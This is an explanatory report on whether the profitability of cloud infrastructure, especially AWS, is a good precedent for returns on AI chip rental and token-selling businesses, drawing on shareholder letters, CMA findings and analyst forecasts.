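# Cloud Computing as a Precedent for Returns on AI Services

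## What cloud providers and AI companies sell

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet instead of buying them. Customers pay for the computing time and storage they use, while the provider owns and maintains the machines. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the usual reference case. The annotated *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (Jassy and Quinn, 2025) reports that AWS revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $108 billion in 2024.

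Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train AI models and sell their output, also deliver a metered service from large data centres. People who argue that spending on AI will pay off therefore usually cite AWS as the precedent. In Amazon's April 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy defends about $200 billion of investment in one year partly by saying that the company went through the same cycle in the first wave of AWS growth and "liked the results". Jassy has an obvious interest in the comparison. Whether it holds depends first on what each kind of company sells.

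### From a building to an hour of computing

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US government's standards institute published for federal agencies, describes a provider that pools its machines and shares them among many customers. Customers can take capacity and give it back when they like, without negotiating with anyone. The provider meters what each customer uses, typically to charge for it. Pooling matters to the economics because customers are busy at different times, so the provider can earn money from several of them on one server in a day.

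Mell and Grance also distinguish three things a provider can sell. With infrastructure, the customer rents processing, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. With a platform, the customer supplies a program and the provider manages the servers. With software, the customer uses a finished application, such as email in a web browser. Businesses generally use "cloud infrastructure" more loosely, to mean computing, storage and databases that customers rent over the internet and pay for by use.

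Before it can sell any of this, the provider has to buy land, secure power, put up a building and fill it with servers and network equipment. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital spending, or capex. According to Jassy's letter, the provider pays for these things 6 to 24 months before it can bill a customer, depending on the component.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an hour of computing on an Nvidia A800, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing), costs the owner about $0.79, counting the chip's loss of value over time, electricity and maintenance. Large cloud providers charged between $2.82 and $5.64 an hour for comparable chips. Only some of the difference is profit, because the rent also has to cover the building, the network and the staff.

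### From an hour of computing to a token

A model developer pays for training, the computation that produces a model, before the model earns anything. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Developers meter inference in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

The step from chip time to tokens has a peculiarity that ordinary server rental lacks. For every token it generates, a chip must read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training has set) out of its memory and then do arithmetic with them. The reading takes the same time whether the chip is working on one request or fifty, so a provider groups requests into a batch and spreads each reading across all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short requests:

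chip-seconds per token = the larger of (reading time ÷ batch size) and (arithmetic time per token)

Adding requests to a batch lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down until the two terms are equal. Beyond that batch size, adding requests makes every user wait longer and doesn't lower the cost any further. The cost of a token is the number of chip-seconds it uses multiplied by the chip's rent per second.

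Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate in Erdil's examples for Nvidia's H100, and generates 100 tokens a second for each user, a speed invented to keep the numbers round. With one user, the chip produces 360,000 tokens an hour at about $5.60 per million, and with fifty users in the batch, it produces 18 million at about 11 cents per million. The calculation is more complicated for large models, because the provider must spread them over many chips that exchange data, and faster answers then cost more per token.

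A seller of tokens therefore depends heavily on having enough requests at any moment, but common cost estimates ignore this. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), most of them divide the token count by the chip's theoretical maximum speed and multiply by its hourly price, which assumes that the chip always runs at full capacity. The paper surveyed more than fifteen public calculators and found that over 90% accept only a model name and a token count.

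*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of two large marketplaces for model output, lists four kinds of tokens that customers are billed for: the customer's prompt, the model's reply, the "reasoning" that some models generate before answering, and repeated prompt text that the provider has already processed and stored. Generated text costs more than prompt text because the model produces it one token at a time but can process a prompt in a single pass. Stored prompt text is usually the cheapest.

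### One request along the chain

The maker of an insurer's claims software might send a 20,000-token accident file to a model and get back a 1,000-token summary. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of a leading Anthropic model as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the request costs 25 cents, with 20 cents for the file and 5 cents for the summary.

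The software company can buy those tokens directly from Anthropic, from a reseller or through an aggregator. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure all resell Anthropic's models alongside their own services. An aggregator is a marketplace that gives access to many models through one account. The leading one, OpenRouter, charges 5.5% when customers buy credit, which comes to a little over a cent on this request.

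However a request is sent, it runs on a chip in a data centre, often one owned by a hyperscaler. Jassy writes that nearly all AI so far has run on Nvidia's chips, though Amazon now uses its own chip, Trainium, for most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for reselling models.

| Link in the chain | Example | What it sells | Unit of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | AI chips | Chip |
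| Hyperscaler | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Computing | Machine-hour |
| Model developer | Anthropic, OpenAI | Model output | Token |
| Reseller or aggregator | Amazon Bedrock, OpenRouter | Other companies' model output | Token, with a fee or a share |
| Application | Claims software | A finished task | Subscription or use |

Money moves through this chain in the opposite direction to the summary. The insurer pays the software company, perhaps a fixed fee per employee however many files it sends. The software company pays for the tokens, the developer pays the cloud provider for chip time, and the cloud provider paid the chip maker months or years earlier.

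Companies also record these payments differently, so two developers with identical sales could report quite different revenue. When a cloud provider sells a dollar's worth of tokens on a developer's behalf, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI books about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

### Two comparisons under one word

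People who call AI "the next cloud" may be making either of two comparisons. The first is between renting out AI chips and renting out ordinary servers. The seller is often the same company, using the same kind of building and charging by the hour, and the main difference is the hardware. The second is between selling model output and selling cloud services. The seller of model output is a model developer, which usually rents its machines, has also paid for training, and charges for a product that did not exist in 2012.

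*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies that adopt language models, describes two options for buyers. A company can pay per million tokens without owning or renting any machines, or it can rent GPUs by the hour and run a model on them itself. If it rents, it pays nothing per token, and its bill is the number of GPUs times the hourly rate times the hours. The second option requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download.

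Good news for cloud providers is weak evidence about AI companies. Jassy reports that AWS sells its new capacity as fast as it can install it, and cites a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI. That shows strong demand for machine-hours, but not whether OpenAI will earn enough from selling tokens to make the purchase worthwhile. If it doesn't, demand for cloud capacity is at risk too.

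Several companies are both cloud providers and AI companies. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing and trains its Gemini models, and Microsoft also runs a cloud and builds models. Their reported cloud revenue can include sales of both machine-hours and tokens, so it is hard to tell from growth in the total which business is growing.

### How close each product comes to a commodity

In economics, a commodity is a good that buyers consider the same no matter who sells it. A baker who needs flour of a certain grade, for example, has no reason to pay one mill more than another. Sellers therefore find it hard to charge more than their rivals, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production.

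An hour on a standard server is fairly close to a commodity, because the seller can state the processor, memory and disk, and a customer's program will give the same results on any matching machine. An hour on a well-known AI chip is standard enough that CME Group planned to list futures contracts on the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips from 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). A futures contract fixes in advance the price of something at a later date, so both sides need to agree on a standard unit.

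The launch slipped because CME could not get approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had asked in August for public comment on such contracts (Reuters, *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows*, 2026). By 29 October it had received more than 100 responses and was still weighing its approach (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

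Even a chip-hour is an imperfect commodity. Nobody can store it, so an unsold hour is lost. The prices in *Beyond Benchmarks* also differ by a factor of two between clouds for comparable chips, which could not last if buyers were indifferent between the clouds.

Answers from leading models are much less interchangeable than flour. Two models given the same accident file will write different summaries, and one may miss the clause that decides the claim. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but handled less than 30% of the tokens in 2025. Buyers might have paid more for closed models because of reliability, habit or fitness for a particular task, which the benchmarks did not capture. The study also found that no single model led in every kind of use.

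With an open-weight model, by contrast, any provider can sell output from the same parameters. By late 2025, more than twenty providers served some of these models. Erdil compared the token prices of two of these models with the cost of renting the chips and found that the prices were less than twice the cost. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) describes an October filing that proposes contracts on token prices as well as chip rents.

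Cloud providers in the 2010s sold more than commodity computing. AWS's computing service, EC2, began with one type of machine, in one location, running only Linux. Amazon then added private networking, storage, databases and, by Jassy's count, hundreds more services. Its first database failed to attract customers, but later ones became central to millions of applications. A customer who builds on one of those databases cannot replace it with a rival's server-hours. AWS's profits came from the mix of computing and other services, so they are a poor guide to what a company selling only machine-hours can expect.

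### A small firm's accounts

The example of an invented firm, Millbrook, illustrates how the measures of return are related. Millbrook spends $3 million on a building and $5 million on servers, so its capex is $8 million. It expects the building to last 30 years and the servers five, which are their useful lives. It spreads each cost evenly over the useful life as depreciation: $0.1 million a year for the building and $1 million for the servers. These lives are close to those Jassy gives for AWS, more than 30 years for data centres and five to six for chips and servers. Power, staff and repairs cost Millbrook another $1 million a year.

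Millbrook would take in $5 million a year if it sold every hour. It sells 60% of its hours, a share called its utilisation, so its revenue is $3 million. Costs are $2.1 million, which leaves an operating profit of $0.9 million. Its operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, is 30%. After 20% tax, $0.72 million is left. Dividing that by the $8 million invested in the business gives a return on invested capital of 9%.

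Whether 9% is good depends on the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors and lenders require. If they require 10%, Millbrook falls short despite its high margin. The table shows that small changes affect the result a lot. For simplicity, the table holds power, staff and repairs fixed.

| Case | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
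| 60% of hours sold | $3.0m | $0.90m | 30% | 9% |
| 70% of hours sold | $3.5m | $1.40m | 40% | 14% |
| 60% sold, prices 10% lower | $2.7m | $0.60m | 22% | 6% |
| 60% sold, servers last four years | $3.0m | $0.65m | 22% | 6.5% |

Instead of a year's revenue, young businesses often quote a run rate, which is revenue from the latest month or quarter scaled up to twelve months. Jassy puts the run rate of AWS's AI business above $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A run rate is useful when sales are growing quickly, but it assumes that revenue will stay at its latest level, and it leaves out costs.

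### The question and what decides it

AWS bought machines well before they brought in any revenue, and later profited from them. The question is whether either group of AI companies, those that rent out chips or those that sell model output, can expect the same, and on what evidence.

Millbrook's accounts reflect most of the factors that determine returns. The effect of a price cut depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity that customers buy for each one per cent fall in price. Revenue grows after a cut only if elasticity exceeds one. Millbrook would have to sell about 11% more hours to make up for a 10% cut. Low utilisation reduces a token seller's returns through both idle chips and half-empty batches. The useful life of machines and models also matters. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months.

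The accounts don't show how easily customers can change supplier. The switching cost, which is whatever a customer must spend or lose to do so, is high for a company whose records are in one cloud's database. It may be low for a software company that reaches AI models through an aggregator or already buys from several model developers at once, a practice economists call multi-homing.

Contracts determine who bears the loss if demand falls short. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and the analyst calls that revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the filing for its share sale that Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers billions of dollars under long commitments, while its customers can leave at any time.

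## How cloud infrastructure became profitable in the 2010s

Amazon launched AWS, the precedent that people cite, in 2006 but did not report its revenue separately until April 2015, as Datamation notes. Until then, outsiders could only guess whether it made money. In his April 2026 letter on Amazon's website, Jassy says AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after launch and compares that figure with today's AI revenue.

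### The first published profit

In his letter opening Amazon's annual report for 2014, founder Jeff Bezos recalls that "sensible people worried (often!)" that AWS and two other large projects could not work. Bezos doesn't give their reasons, but the worry was understandable. Amazon was a retailer that earned less than 4 cents of operating profit on each dollar of North American sales, and it was buying large numbers of machines to rent out by the hour.

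Bezos agreed that AWS needed a lot of capital but argued that it needed far less than the arrangement it was replacing, in which every company ran its own data centre and almost always used less than 20% of it. He expected strong returns and wrote that Amazon liked the results of its analyses, but he published no figures from them.

In April 2015, Amazon (2015) published its first figures for AWS, which showed first-quarter revenue of $1.57 billion and operating income of $265 million, a margin of 17%. AWS accounted for 7% of the company's sales and more than a third of the combined operating income of its three divisions.

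The same release showed that AWS's revenue had grown by 49% in a year but its operating income by only 8%, so its margin had fallen from 23%. Falling prices probably explain part of that. The AWS figures also left out the cost of the shares that Amazon gives employees as pay, which was $407 million across the company that quarter. Amazon began charging this cost to its divisions in 2016, so the margins it first published for 2014 and 2015 are higher than they would be under the later rules.

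The margin recovered quickly. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2015, Amazon reported that AWS's revenue had grown 69% to $2.4 billion, with an operating margin of 28.5%, again excluding stock-based compensation.

### AWS's accounts from 2009 to 2025

The table combines these early figures with those from Amazon's (2026) annual filing for 2025. For 2014 and 2015, the spending column includes only equipment that AWS leased, so the true totals were higher.

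| Year | Revenue | Operating margin | Added property and equipment | Additions as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $0.06bn (run rate) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| 2014 | $4.6bn | 23% in first quarter, 17% in fourth | Over $3.0bn | Over 60% |
| 2015 | $7.9bn | 17% in first quarter, 28.5% in fourth | Over $3.7bn | Over 45% |
| 2023 | $90.8bn | 27% | $24.8bn | 27% |
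| 2024 | $107.6bn | 37% | $53.3bn | 50% |
| 2025 | $128.7bn | 35% | $96.5bn | 75% |

AWS's operating margin stayed between 25% and 30% in every year from 2017 to 2023, according to *Appendix E* of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's inquiry into the cloud market. AWS's operating profit rose from $14 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2024.

AWS therefore did not need its present size to make good margins. Its margin was already close to 30% at the end of 2015, and its annual revenue has since grown about sixteenfold at roughly that margin.

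### Why fast growth uses up cash

Margins are a poor measure of cash, and the difference between the two matters in a business that pays for its machines long before it uses them. The usual measure of cash is free cash flow, which is the cash from a company's operations minus what it spends on property and equipment.

A cloud provider spends 6 to 24 months paying for buildings and machines before it can bill anyone for them. Once customers move in, the cash comes back gradually over the life of the equipment. By then, a fast-growing provider is already paying for a larger building, which costs more than the first one brings in.

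In this example, which uses invented numbers, a provider spends $100 million on capacity in its first year, doubles the amount each year until the fourth, and then holds it steady. Each $100 million of capacity starts earning a year after the provider pays for it. It brings in $40 million a year after running costs for five years, or $200 million in total. The last column shows a worse provider, whose capacity brings in only $15 million a year and so never pays for itself.

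| Year | Spent on new capacity | Cash from earlier capacity | Free cash flow | Free cash flow of the worse provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $0m | −$100m | −$100m |
| 2 | $200m | $40m | −$160m | −$185m |
| 3 | $400m | $120m | −$280m | −$355m |
| 4 | $800m | $280m | −$520m | −$695m |
| 5 | $800m | $600m | −$200m | −$575m |
| 6 | $800m | $920m | +$120m | −$455m |

For four years, both providers lose more cash each year than the year before, so they would be hard to tell apart from those years alone. The difference becomes obvious when spending levels off, because revenue from the good provider's earlier capacity then catches up with its bills. Negative free cash flow during fast growth is therefore weak evidence of whether the investment will succeed or fail, even though AWS once went through the same thing.

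Capital spending lowers profit much later than it lowers cash, because depreciation starts only when a machine goes into use and is then spread over years. In 2025, AWS added $96.5 billion of property and equipment but charged only $21.5 billion of depreciation against its profit. Its operating income still rose 14%.

### How far spending ran ahead of revenue

Amazon doesn't publish free cash flow for AWS alone, so the figures here cover the whole company, including its warehouses and shops. Amazon reported free cash flow of $3.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2015, but that figure is too flattering because it leaves out $4.2 billion of equipment that Amazon acquired on leases and would pay for over time. On a stricter measure that subtracts leased equipment, Amazon (2016) reported an outflow of $2.2 billion in 2014 and an inflow of $2.5 billion in 2015.

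AWS explains only part of that turn, but its figures fit the pattern. Between 2014 and 2015, its revenue grew by about 70%, while the equipment it added under leases grew by less than 25%.

Early spending was also high but limited relative to current sales. Leased equipment alone came to over 60% of AWS's revenue in 2014. In the twelve months to March 2015, all of Amazon added less than $10 billion of property, including warehouses, while AWS had sales of about $5 billion. Even if all that property had been for AWS, it would have spent at most about two dollars for each dollar of sales.

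The present wave of investment started from a much larger business. From 2023 to 2025, AWS's yearly additions to property and equipment almost quadrupled, while its revenue rose by 42%. Additions reached 75% of revenue in 2025, which isn't obviously a higher share than in 2014. In 2015, however, revenue was growing faster than spending on leased equipment, while in 2025 spending was growing much faster than revenue.

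Amazon reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion for 2024, but an outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, which it attributed mainly to investment in AI (Amazon, 2026). Revenue has begun to respond, and AWS grew by 37% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in 18 quarters. AWS is at roughly the fourth year of the invented example, and its spending hasn't levelled off yet.

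### What the UK regulator measured

A business with a 30% margin can still earn a poor return if it needs enough capital, as Millbrook's accounts showed. Amazon doesn't publish a return on capital for AWS. The best outside estimate comes from the CMA, which wanted to know whether the largest cloud providers faced enough competition. The CMA reasoned that in a competitive market, high returns attract rivals, who push prices down until investors earn only about what they require. Returns that stay well above that level for years suggest that something is keeping rivals out.

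The CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years (*Cloud services market investigation*, summary of final decision, 31 July 2025).

To reach that finding, the CMA calculated each company's return on capital employed:

return on capital employed = operating profit before tax ÷ capital employed

AWS's capital employed is the assets in the business, mostly data centres and equipment, minus what AWS owes its suppliers and what customers have paid in advance. The CMA left out cash and investments because they fund the business and customers don't use them.

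Next it estimated the return that investors would have required. Amazon and Microsoft have little long-term debt, so the CMA counted only the return that shareholders expect and used a standard formula:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × (expected market return − risk-free rate)

Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market as a whole. In the CMA's low case, the risk-free rate after inflation is 0.2%, the market return is 6.2% and beta is 1.0, which gives 6.2%. Adding 2% inflation and allowing for 15% tax brings it to 9.8%. The high case comes to 13.9%, and the CMA rounded the range to 10–14%.

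The CMA compares returns with the range that investors require, both before tax, whereas Millbrook's accounts report return on invested capital after tax. Millbrook's 9% would be about 11% on the CMA's measure, towards the bottom of that range.

The CMA kept its preferred estimate of AWS's return on capital confidential, except to say that it exceeded 20% in every year from 2018 to 2024. It published two alternatives, the first of which subtracts an estimate of AWS's short-term liabilities when calculating capital. The second doesn't subtract any, which overstates the capital and so gives a deliberately low return.

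| AWS's return on capital employed | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets minus estimated short-term debts | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| All assets | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

Even the lowest number, 23%, is well above 14%. The CMA found that AWS's return had exceeded its cost of capital every year since 2015 and had been above 20% since 2016. The CMA's data start in 2014, which implies that AWS's return did not clearly exceed its cost of capital that year, eight years after AWS launched.

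Repeating the second calculation for 2025 with the figures in Amazon's filing gives a return of 18%. AWS's assets grew by 62% that year, to $253 billion, while its operating income grew by 14%. Some of the new property was probably not earning anything yet, and dividing instead by the average of the assets at the start and end of the year gives 22%. The same method gives 30% for 2024, so the return fell sharply either way. It remains above the CMA's range for the cost of capital.

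Microsoft was harder to assess because it doesn't track operating profit for Azure, its public cloud. The CMA estimated it by allocating Azure a share of the overheads of a larger division, Cloud & Enterprise, based on revenue. On every measure it tried, Azure's return exceeded the cost of capital from the 2021 financial year onward and was above 20% in the latest three years. The whole division earned more than 45% in each of the seven years to 2024, but that figure is a poor guide to the profits from renting out computers because the division also sells software, such as Windows Server, for customers to run on their own machines.

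The CMA also found that AI services had lower gross margins than the rest of Azure. It expected that Microsoft's cloud returns for 2023 and 2024 would have been higher without those services.

### The companies' objections

AWS and Microsoft disputed both the returns and the cost of capital that the CMA compared. AWS wanted the CMA to calculate its cost of capital using Amazon's own beta and tax rate instead of averages with Microsoft. Microsoft argued that the two companies together make up so much of the US stock index, about 10%, that measuring their shares against it understates their risk. The CMA reran its estimate with company-specific figures and got a cost of capital of 9.7–14.6% for AWS. The lowest published return was 23%, so the new estimate did not change the finding that returns exceeded the cost of capital.

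AWS also argued that its capital should include intangible assets such as its brand and goodwill (the amount paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets), which would lower its calculated return. The CMA replied that it counts an intangible asset only if the company spent extra money to create it and can identify it separately, and that AWS had given no evidence of such spending on its brand. Adding estimates for the intangible assets from AWS's acquisitions changed the return by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

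Another complaint concerned the decision by AWS and Microsoft to lengthen the assumed lives of their servers, which lowers the yearly depreciation charge and raises profit. According to the CMA, longer lives also keep the machines on the books at a higher value, so capital rises too and the effect on the return is small. Neither company supplied enough data to test this over the whole period.

Microsoft's best point was that much of its spending on Azure went to assets that had reached the end of their lives before 2018 and so did not appear in the accounts the CMA used. The CMA answered that those assets had also earned revenue in years outside its analysis and no longer contributed to the business. That is a fair answer for a regulator asking whether competition works today, but an investor deciding whether to start such a business needs to know the return over its whole life, including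 the early years of high spending and low revenue. The CMA's figures don't measure that return for Microsoft or AWS.

### Google's fifteen years

The CMA calculated returns only for the two leaders. It left out Google, the third-largest provider, partly because Google's returns would have been negative for most of the period.

Google began selling cloud services in 2008, two years after Amazon, and its cloud division reported its first annual profit in 2023. In 2018 the division had an operating margin of −74%, meaning it spent $1.74 for every dollar it took in. The margin improved to −43% in 2020, −11% in 2022, 5% in 2023, and 14% in 2024.

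An accounting change helped Google's cloud business become profitable in 2023. That January, Google extended the assumed life of its servers from four years to six. When the CMA restated the 2021 and 2022 margins on the new basis, they rose by about four percentage points. If the change raised the 2023 margin by as much, the business would have roughly broken even without it. The change is too small to explain the 14% margin a year later.

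Google Cloud lost about $12 billion from 2020 to 2022, under the accounting Google used at the time. It made about $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined, which did not make up for those losses or the earlier ones. These figures include Workspace, Google's office software, so the results for infrastructure alone may have been better or worse.

Google could afford to wait for its cloud business to make money because its advertising business covered the losses. Its record is evidence that a large company can lose money on cloud services for more than a decade and still make the business profitable. It is much weaker evidence that the business was bound to be lucrative for anyone who spent enough.

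### The firms that left

Some large companies left the public cloud market. Hewlett-Packard announced in October 2015 that it would close its Helion public cloud the following January. Verizon, the US telephone company, told customers in February 2016 that it would shut its public cloud that April. Both decisions came within a year after Amazon, the market leader, first published a profit for its cloud business.

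Rackspace is a less clear-cut case. It had been one of AWS's better-known rivals, but in 2015 it began selling support to companies that ran their software on AWS. It kept its own cloud, though much of its future business now lay in helping customers use other providers' clouds.

According to the CMA, challengers have not succeeded because a provider must sink a great deal of money into data centres and networks before it can compete, and because large providers have lower average costs than small ones. Customers also prefer a supplier with a wide range of services, and they rarely switch. In the UK and the European Economic Area combined, AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5–10%.

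Smaller providers that stayed in the market generally earned less. The CMA estimated that OVHcloud, a French company, had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 25% to 52% on its public cloud between 2020 and 2024. Microsoft's broader cloud business had a gross margin of 67% to 72%. Oracle, which entered in 2016, did better than most latecomers, and the CMA estimated its operating margins at between 10% and 30%.

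A study of returns that covers only AWS and Microsoft therefore suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out the companies that didn't succeed. For the industry as a whole, the correction is probably modest. AWS made about $121 billion of operating profit from 2020 to 2024, ten times what Google's cloud lost in its last three unprofitable years. The companies that left the market had also spent far less than the leaders, so most of the money invested in cloud infrastructure came from companies that earned a good return on it.

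The odds for a single entrant were much worse. Six companies named here were competing with AWS in public cloud services by the early 2010s: Microsoft, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Verizon, Rackspace and OVHcloud. Of these, only Microsoft has been found in published work to have earned returns above its cost of capital. An investor in 2010 who was right about the growth of cloud computing could still have lost money by backing the wrong provider.

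## How cloud growth is projected onto AI revenue

People who use the cloud as a precedent for AI mostly project AI revenue from the rate at which cloud revenue grew, or from the share of the market the cloud had won by a certain age. Critics start from the money companies have already spent on AI and calculate how much revenue would repay it. Both calculations are simple, and their results depend on a few assumptions.

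### Jassy's comparison at three years

In his April 2026 letter, Jassy compares AWS's $58 million run rate three years after launch with the run rate of its AI services in the first quarter of 2026, which was more than $15 billion, or nearly 260 times as much. GeekWire reported that Amazon had not published such a figure before. All of AWS had a run rate of $142 billion at the end of 2025, so AI brought in about a tenth of its revenue.

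The comparison is good evidence that businesses will pay for AI services early on, but it is a weak forecast because the two businesses have little in common except their age. AWS started in 2006 as an unfamiliar product from a retailer. Jassy seems to count AI's age from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, AWS had revenue of $90.8 billion and already had the data centres, sales staff and customers. Jassy writes that customers want to run AI close to the applications and data they keep at AWS.

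It would be more useful to compare AWS's cloud business and its AI services at the same level of revenue. At the end of 2015, AWS had a revenue run rate of about $9.6 billion and an operating margin of 28.5%. Its AI services now have a higher run rate, but Amazon CEO Andy Jassy gives no profit figure for them.

Amazon has probably also spent much more capital per dollar of AI revenue than it did earlier per dollar of cloud revenue. In the year to March 2015, AWS invested at most about two dollars for each dollar of sales. Its yearly additions to property and equipment rose by about $72 billion between 2023 and 2025. If the whole increase went to AI, AWS invested nearly five dollars in 2025 for each dollar of annualized AI revenue in early 2026. The true ratio is uncertain, because some of the increase was for other services and some of the new equipment was not yet producing revenue.

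Amazon has a financial interest in optimism about AI beyond its own spending plan, because it owns part of Anthropic. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on that investment and net income of $30.3 billion.

Jassy also told investors in October that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). EC2 sells machine-hours and Bedrock sells tokens, mostly from other companies' models, so they might not earn the same profit even at the same revenue.

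### The adoption curve

Morgan Stanley, the US investment bank, uses the market share that cloud computing won over time. 李, in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, a Chinese-language account of the bank's research, gives the main numbers. The method comes down to one multiplication:

enterprise AI spending in a year = size of the knowledge-work market × share that AI has won by that year

The bank estimates the market at $20 trillion to $30 trillion. If AI follows the adoption curve of the public cloud, it will have won about 4% of that market by 2027, when companies will spend about $812 billion on it. That figure is based on the low end of the range, and 4% of the high end would be $1.2 trillion.

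Only the share used in the forecast comes from the history of the cloud. The cloud curve tracks the share of computing that companies moved to rented machines, but a $20 trillion market is far larger than all spending on computing. Tunguz, in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, puts worldwide IT spending at about $9 trillion in 2030 and the market for enterprise software at about $1.4 trillion today. Four per cent of $9 trillion is $360 billion, less than half of Morgan Stanley's figure. The rest of the forecast depends on companies using AI to do some of the work their employees do now.

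Morgan Stanley thinks AI may spread faster than the cloud did, because a company can start using a model without moving its systems to another data centre and may see measurable gains sooner. In the second quarter of 2026, about 25% of S&P 500 companies could quantify their benefits from generative AI, up from 14% a year earlier.

The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and found that 40% had cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. This is consistent with the S&P 500 figure, and together they suggest that measurable but modest gains are common.

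Both sides also cite the spread of electricity. Jassy writes that electricity took 40 years to transform industry and that AI appears to be moving ten times faster. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, use the same history to argue for patience. Only 5% of mechanical power was electric in 1900, and the share took another 30 years to reach 80%, partly because factories had to rearrange their floors before the new motors saved much. Jassy bases his claim about speed largely on the number of people using chatbots, which is weak evidence of how quickly companies reorganise their work. Bernstein and Cummings expect that reorganisation to be slow.

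### Replacing a bill or adding one

Much of the cloud's early growth came from money companies were already spending, because a company that rented servers could stop buying them. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on its own machines and uses 20% of their capacity, the level Bezos described. If it can rent the computing it uses for $400,000, the cloud provider gains that revenue and the firm saves $600,000. The firm can justify the switch by the savings alone, without estimating any gain in productivity. Start-ups that had never owned a server also brought some new spending.

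An insurer that uses a model to summarize 20,000 accident files a year, at 25 cents a file, pays $5,000. If each summary saves a claims handler 15 minutes, the insurer saves 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three people. That time is worth far more than $5,000, so the seller could charge much more and still leave the insurer better off. But the $5,000 is an extra cost until the insurer employs fewer handlers, avoids hiring, or gives the handlers other work that earns money.

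Token sellers have a larger possible market than cloud providers had, because wages are a much bigger cost than servers. But tokens are harder to sell than cloud services were. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that some firms are cutting back on AI spending, and that large ones such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open-weight models. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in a month. This is only an anecdote, but it helps explain why finance chiefs are watching AI spending.

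Some AI spending replaces existing bills, for example when a company cancels a software subscription or an outsourcing contract. Nobody has published a reliable split between replacement and new spending, and the split matters a great deal to any forecast that assumes AI revenue will grow as cloud revenue did.

### Three curves for AWS

A guest columnist for GeekWire outlined possible paths for AWS's revenue, starting from the first quarter of 2026, when it was $37.6 billion, 28% more than a year before. In the bull case, growth keeps accelerating and AWS reaches about $66 billion a quarter by the end of 2027. In the bear case, revenue rises by $2 billion each quarter and reaches about $52 billion. In the catastrophe case, demand for AI falls and the chips never earn back their cost. The columnist expected it to be clear by the first quarter of 2027 which path AWS was on.

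Two quarters of results have come in since. Amazon (2026) reported AWS revenue of $46.0 billion for the third quarter, up 39.3%. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍) reports that AWS's run rate rose 8.9% from the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $42.2 billion. The table fills in the columnist's bull path by assuming constant growth of 8.4% a quarter.

| Quarter | Bull case | Bear case | Actual |
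|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2026 | $37.6bn | $37.6bn | $37.6bn |
| Second quarter 2026 | $40.7bn | $39.6bn | $42.2bn |
| Third quarter 2026 | $44.2bn | $41.6bn | $46.0bn |
| Fourth quarter 2027 | $66bn | $52bn | Not yet known |

AWS is ahead of the bull case. An accelerating path would start lower than the constant one in the table, so if anything the table understates the lead. Revenue rose by $3.8 billion in the third quarter, less than the $4.6 billion increase in the second but still almost twice the bear case's increase.

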